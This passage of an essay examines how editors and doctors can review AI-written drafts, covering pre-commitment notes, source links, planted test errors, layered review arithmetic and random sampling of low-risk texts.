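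Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that simply showed the advice with an explanation. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A newsroom that chose its software by asking editors which version they liked best might therefore reject the one that helps them catch the most errors.

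An editor who writes a whole article before opening the AI draft loses most of the benefit of AI. For the doctors in the Seoul study, writing a discharge note and then editing an AI draft of the same note would take nearly one and a half times as long as just writing the note.

Writing down a brief judgment before seeing the draft would take less time. Before opening a draft reply, a doctor could read the patient's message and note the most dangerous plausible diagnosis and how soon the patient needs care. A doctor who wrote "possible ketoacidosis, today" would be less likely to approve a draft that gave advice for a stomach virus. Similarly, a reporter could write down a meeting's most important decision before opening the AI's summary. If each note took 15 seconds, reviewing 100 drafts would take an extra 25 minutes.

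The method can help only if the reviewer thinks of the right point. It probably works best for catching important omissions and worst for catching small errors such as a wrong date. Buçinca and colleagues tested choices between ingredients, not the approval of prose, so a clinic or newsroom would still have to measure whether the method catches more errors.

### Linking each claim to its source

If each claim in a draft links to the passage that supports it, an editor doesn't have to search for the evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested something similar with 308 people who answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it gave an explanation, and relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources.

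This is good evidence for showing sources, and a reason not to replace them with a model's explanation. Readers can compare an answer with a source, but an explanation can be as fluent and as false as the answer.

The linked source must be the original, however. At Ars Technica, a link to Shambaugh's blog post would have exposed the error, but a link to the reporter's notes would not have. For a medical note, the best link would play the relevant seconds of the recording, because a transcript may contain the same mistake as the note.

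Editors also have to open the links and read the sources, because some of the invented references at NeurIPS had working links. Software could help by displaying the source passage beside each claim. If an editor takes 30 seconds to compare each of 20 claims with its source, the check adds ten minutes to the review. Finding the passages without links would take much longer.

Links don't help an editor find omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. To find them, the editor has to start with the source and check whether each important point appears in the draft. This is slower, and for a long council meeting it may be practical only for the formal decisions.

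### Planting errors in routine work

Airports track how well security screeners perform by planting fake threats in their routine work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was not real. If the screener misses it, the software reports the miss. This gives the airport a catch rate from ordinary work and gives screeners feedback on threats they might otherwise never see.

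Giving reviewers faulty examples may also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. This supports giving reviewers regular bursts of faulty examples more directly than it supports scattering a few through the day.

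A newsroom could apply the idea to AI drafts by having software change a number, replace a quotation or delete an important fact in a small share of them. After the editor approves or corrects the draft, the software would reveal the planted error and restore the original text. It must do this before anyone can publish the draft, so that the error doesn't reach readers. A clinic could reduce this risk by adding already answered messages to a doctor's queue and blocking the replies from being sent.

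Measuring a catch rate this way takes many planted errors. With 20 errors and a true catch rate of one-third, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100, it falls to about nine. If an editor approves 50 drafts a day, one of which contains a planted error, collecting 100 results takes 20 working weeks. Ten editors together would need only two weeks, but this would give the catch rate for the group, not for each editor.

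Each planted error also takes up time that the editor could have spent on a real one. Editors may learn to recognise artificial errors, or resent the test if managers use it to punish them. Telling editors that some errors are planted, but not where, would avoid the worst of the resentment. No newsroom seems to have published results from such a system, so nobody knows how much it would raise an editor's catch rate. Even if the rate didn't rise, the newsroom would learn what its approval step catches.

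### One hundred faulty drafts

Suppose 100 AI drafts each contain one serious error. An approver who misses two-thirds of errors, as the doctors answering patients did on average, would let about 67 through. A second approver with the same miss rate helps less if the two tend to miss the same errors.

| Review | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One approver who misses two-thirds | 67 |
| Two such approvers, with independent misses | 44 |
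| Two such approvers who miss the same errors | 67 |
| A transcriptionist and then a doctor, at the rates measured on dictated notes | 4 or 5 |

The figure of 4 or 5 comes from the dictated notes, in which 4.0% of all errors and 4.5% of clinically significant errors remained after both stages.

These figures come from different tasks, so they illustrate how the design of review can matter but cannot be used to predict what a newsroom or clinic would achieve. Many of the dictation errors were obvious wrong words, which are much easier to find than a missing diagnosis.

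The comparison suggests giving reviewers a source to check against, as the transcriptionists had, before adding another reader. To cut the number of escaped errors from 67 to 5, a second reviewer would have to catch about 93% of the errors the first missed. A reviewer who compares the draft with a recording might manage that, at least for errors the recording can reveal, but one who only rereads the draft is unlikely to.

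### The case against heavy review

Approvers have to read the sound drafts as well as the faulty ones. If one draft in ten is faulty, they have to read 1,000 drafts to look for 100 errors. A second approver who spends five minutes on each draft would need 83 hours. If the two approvers miss errors independently, the second would stop about 22 more, which is nearly four hours of reading per error. That much time might be reasonable for catching false accusations but not wrong opening hours. If both approvers miss the same errors, the second would stop no more.

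The second approver can also introduce errors, as the *Chicago Tribune* copy editor did when reworking a headline. If the approver adds an error to 2% of the 1,000 drafts, the 20 new errors almost cancel out the 22 removed. A reviewer who reports problems to the writer instead of rewriting the text would add fewer errors, although the writer then has to answer the queries.

Waiting for approval can also cause harm. A storm warning held for an hour may arrive too late. European law allows an organisation to publish an AI-written warning without review if it labels the text. For urgent messages based on reliable measurements, a label and an automatic check of the numbers may be safer than waiting for an editor.

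Heavy review can also become impossible as the number of drafts grows. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that if the texts need more total review time than the reviewers have, some go unread or all get less attention. Naito cites research on patent examiners who received less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average.

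In Lijo's model of checking time, missed errors can rise much faster than output. Suppose an editor has six hours a day, 10% of drafts contain an error, and finding one takes five minutes on average. With 30 drafts, the editor can spend 12 minutes on each and misses about 9% of the errors, or about one every four days. With 60 drafts, the editor has six minutes for each and misses about 30%, or nearly two a day. Doubling the newsroom's output therefore exposes readers to more than six times as many errors.

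Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the amount of material grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones it by about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito therefore argues for limiting how much material enters review. The argument is theoretical and concerns institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as journals and patent offices. A newsroom has more control because it can generate fewer drafts.

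### Sampling low-risk text

A newsroom can save time by fully checking only a random sample of texts in which errors would do little harm, such as search terms or routine sports results. It would still review every text that accuses someone, gives medical advice or quotes a named person.

Sampling stops few errors directly. Suppose an editor has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 low-risk texts. Skimming each for one minute might catch a third of the errors. Checking 100 random texts for ten minutes each might catch 90% of the errors in those texts, but only 9% of all errors. If nothing else changes, skimming stops more errors.

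Sampling's advantage is that it can show the newsroom why errors happen. If the editor finds that the drafting model keeps confusing kick-off times in two time zones, fixing the cause will prevent that error in every later text. An editor who skims might correct some of the wrong times without noticing the pattern. Sampling therefore suits errors that recur and are easy to correct, but it is a poor defence against rare, disastrous ones.

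A random sample also gives an upper limit on how often the texts are wrong. If editors thoroughly check 300 random texts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the texts contain errors. That assumes they would have noticed any errors, so they need the original sources and enough time. The newsroom has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the subjects covered.

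In the EU, a newsroom that reviews only a sample of its AI drafts would presumably have to label the unreviewed ones that concern matters of public interest. Labeling a short traffic report instead of reviewing it is reasonable. Publishers who fear that readers distrust AI labels may prefer to have someone skim everything, but under the Commission's guidelines, a skim wouldn't exempt a text from labeling.

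Reviewers should occasionally check even harmless texts thoroughly. If *Der Spiegel* had followed up a reader's complaint about Relotius's short article on a shell used as a vase, it might have examined his more serious stories three years earlier than it did.
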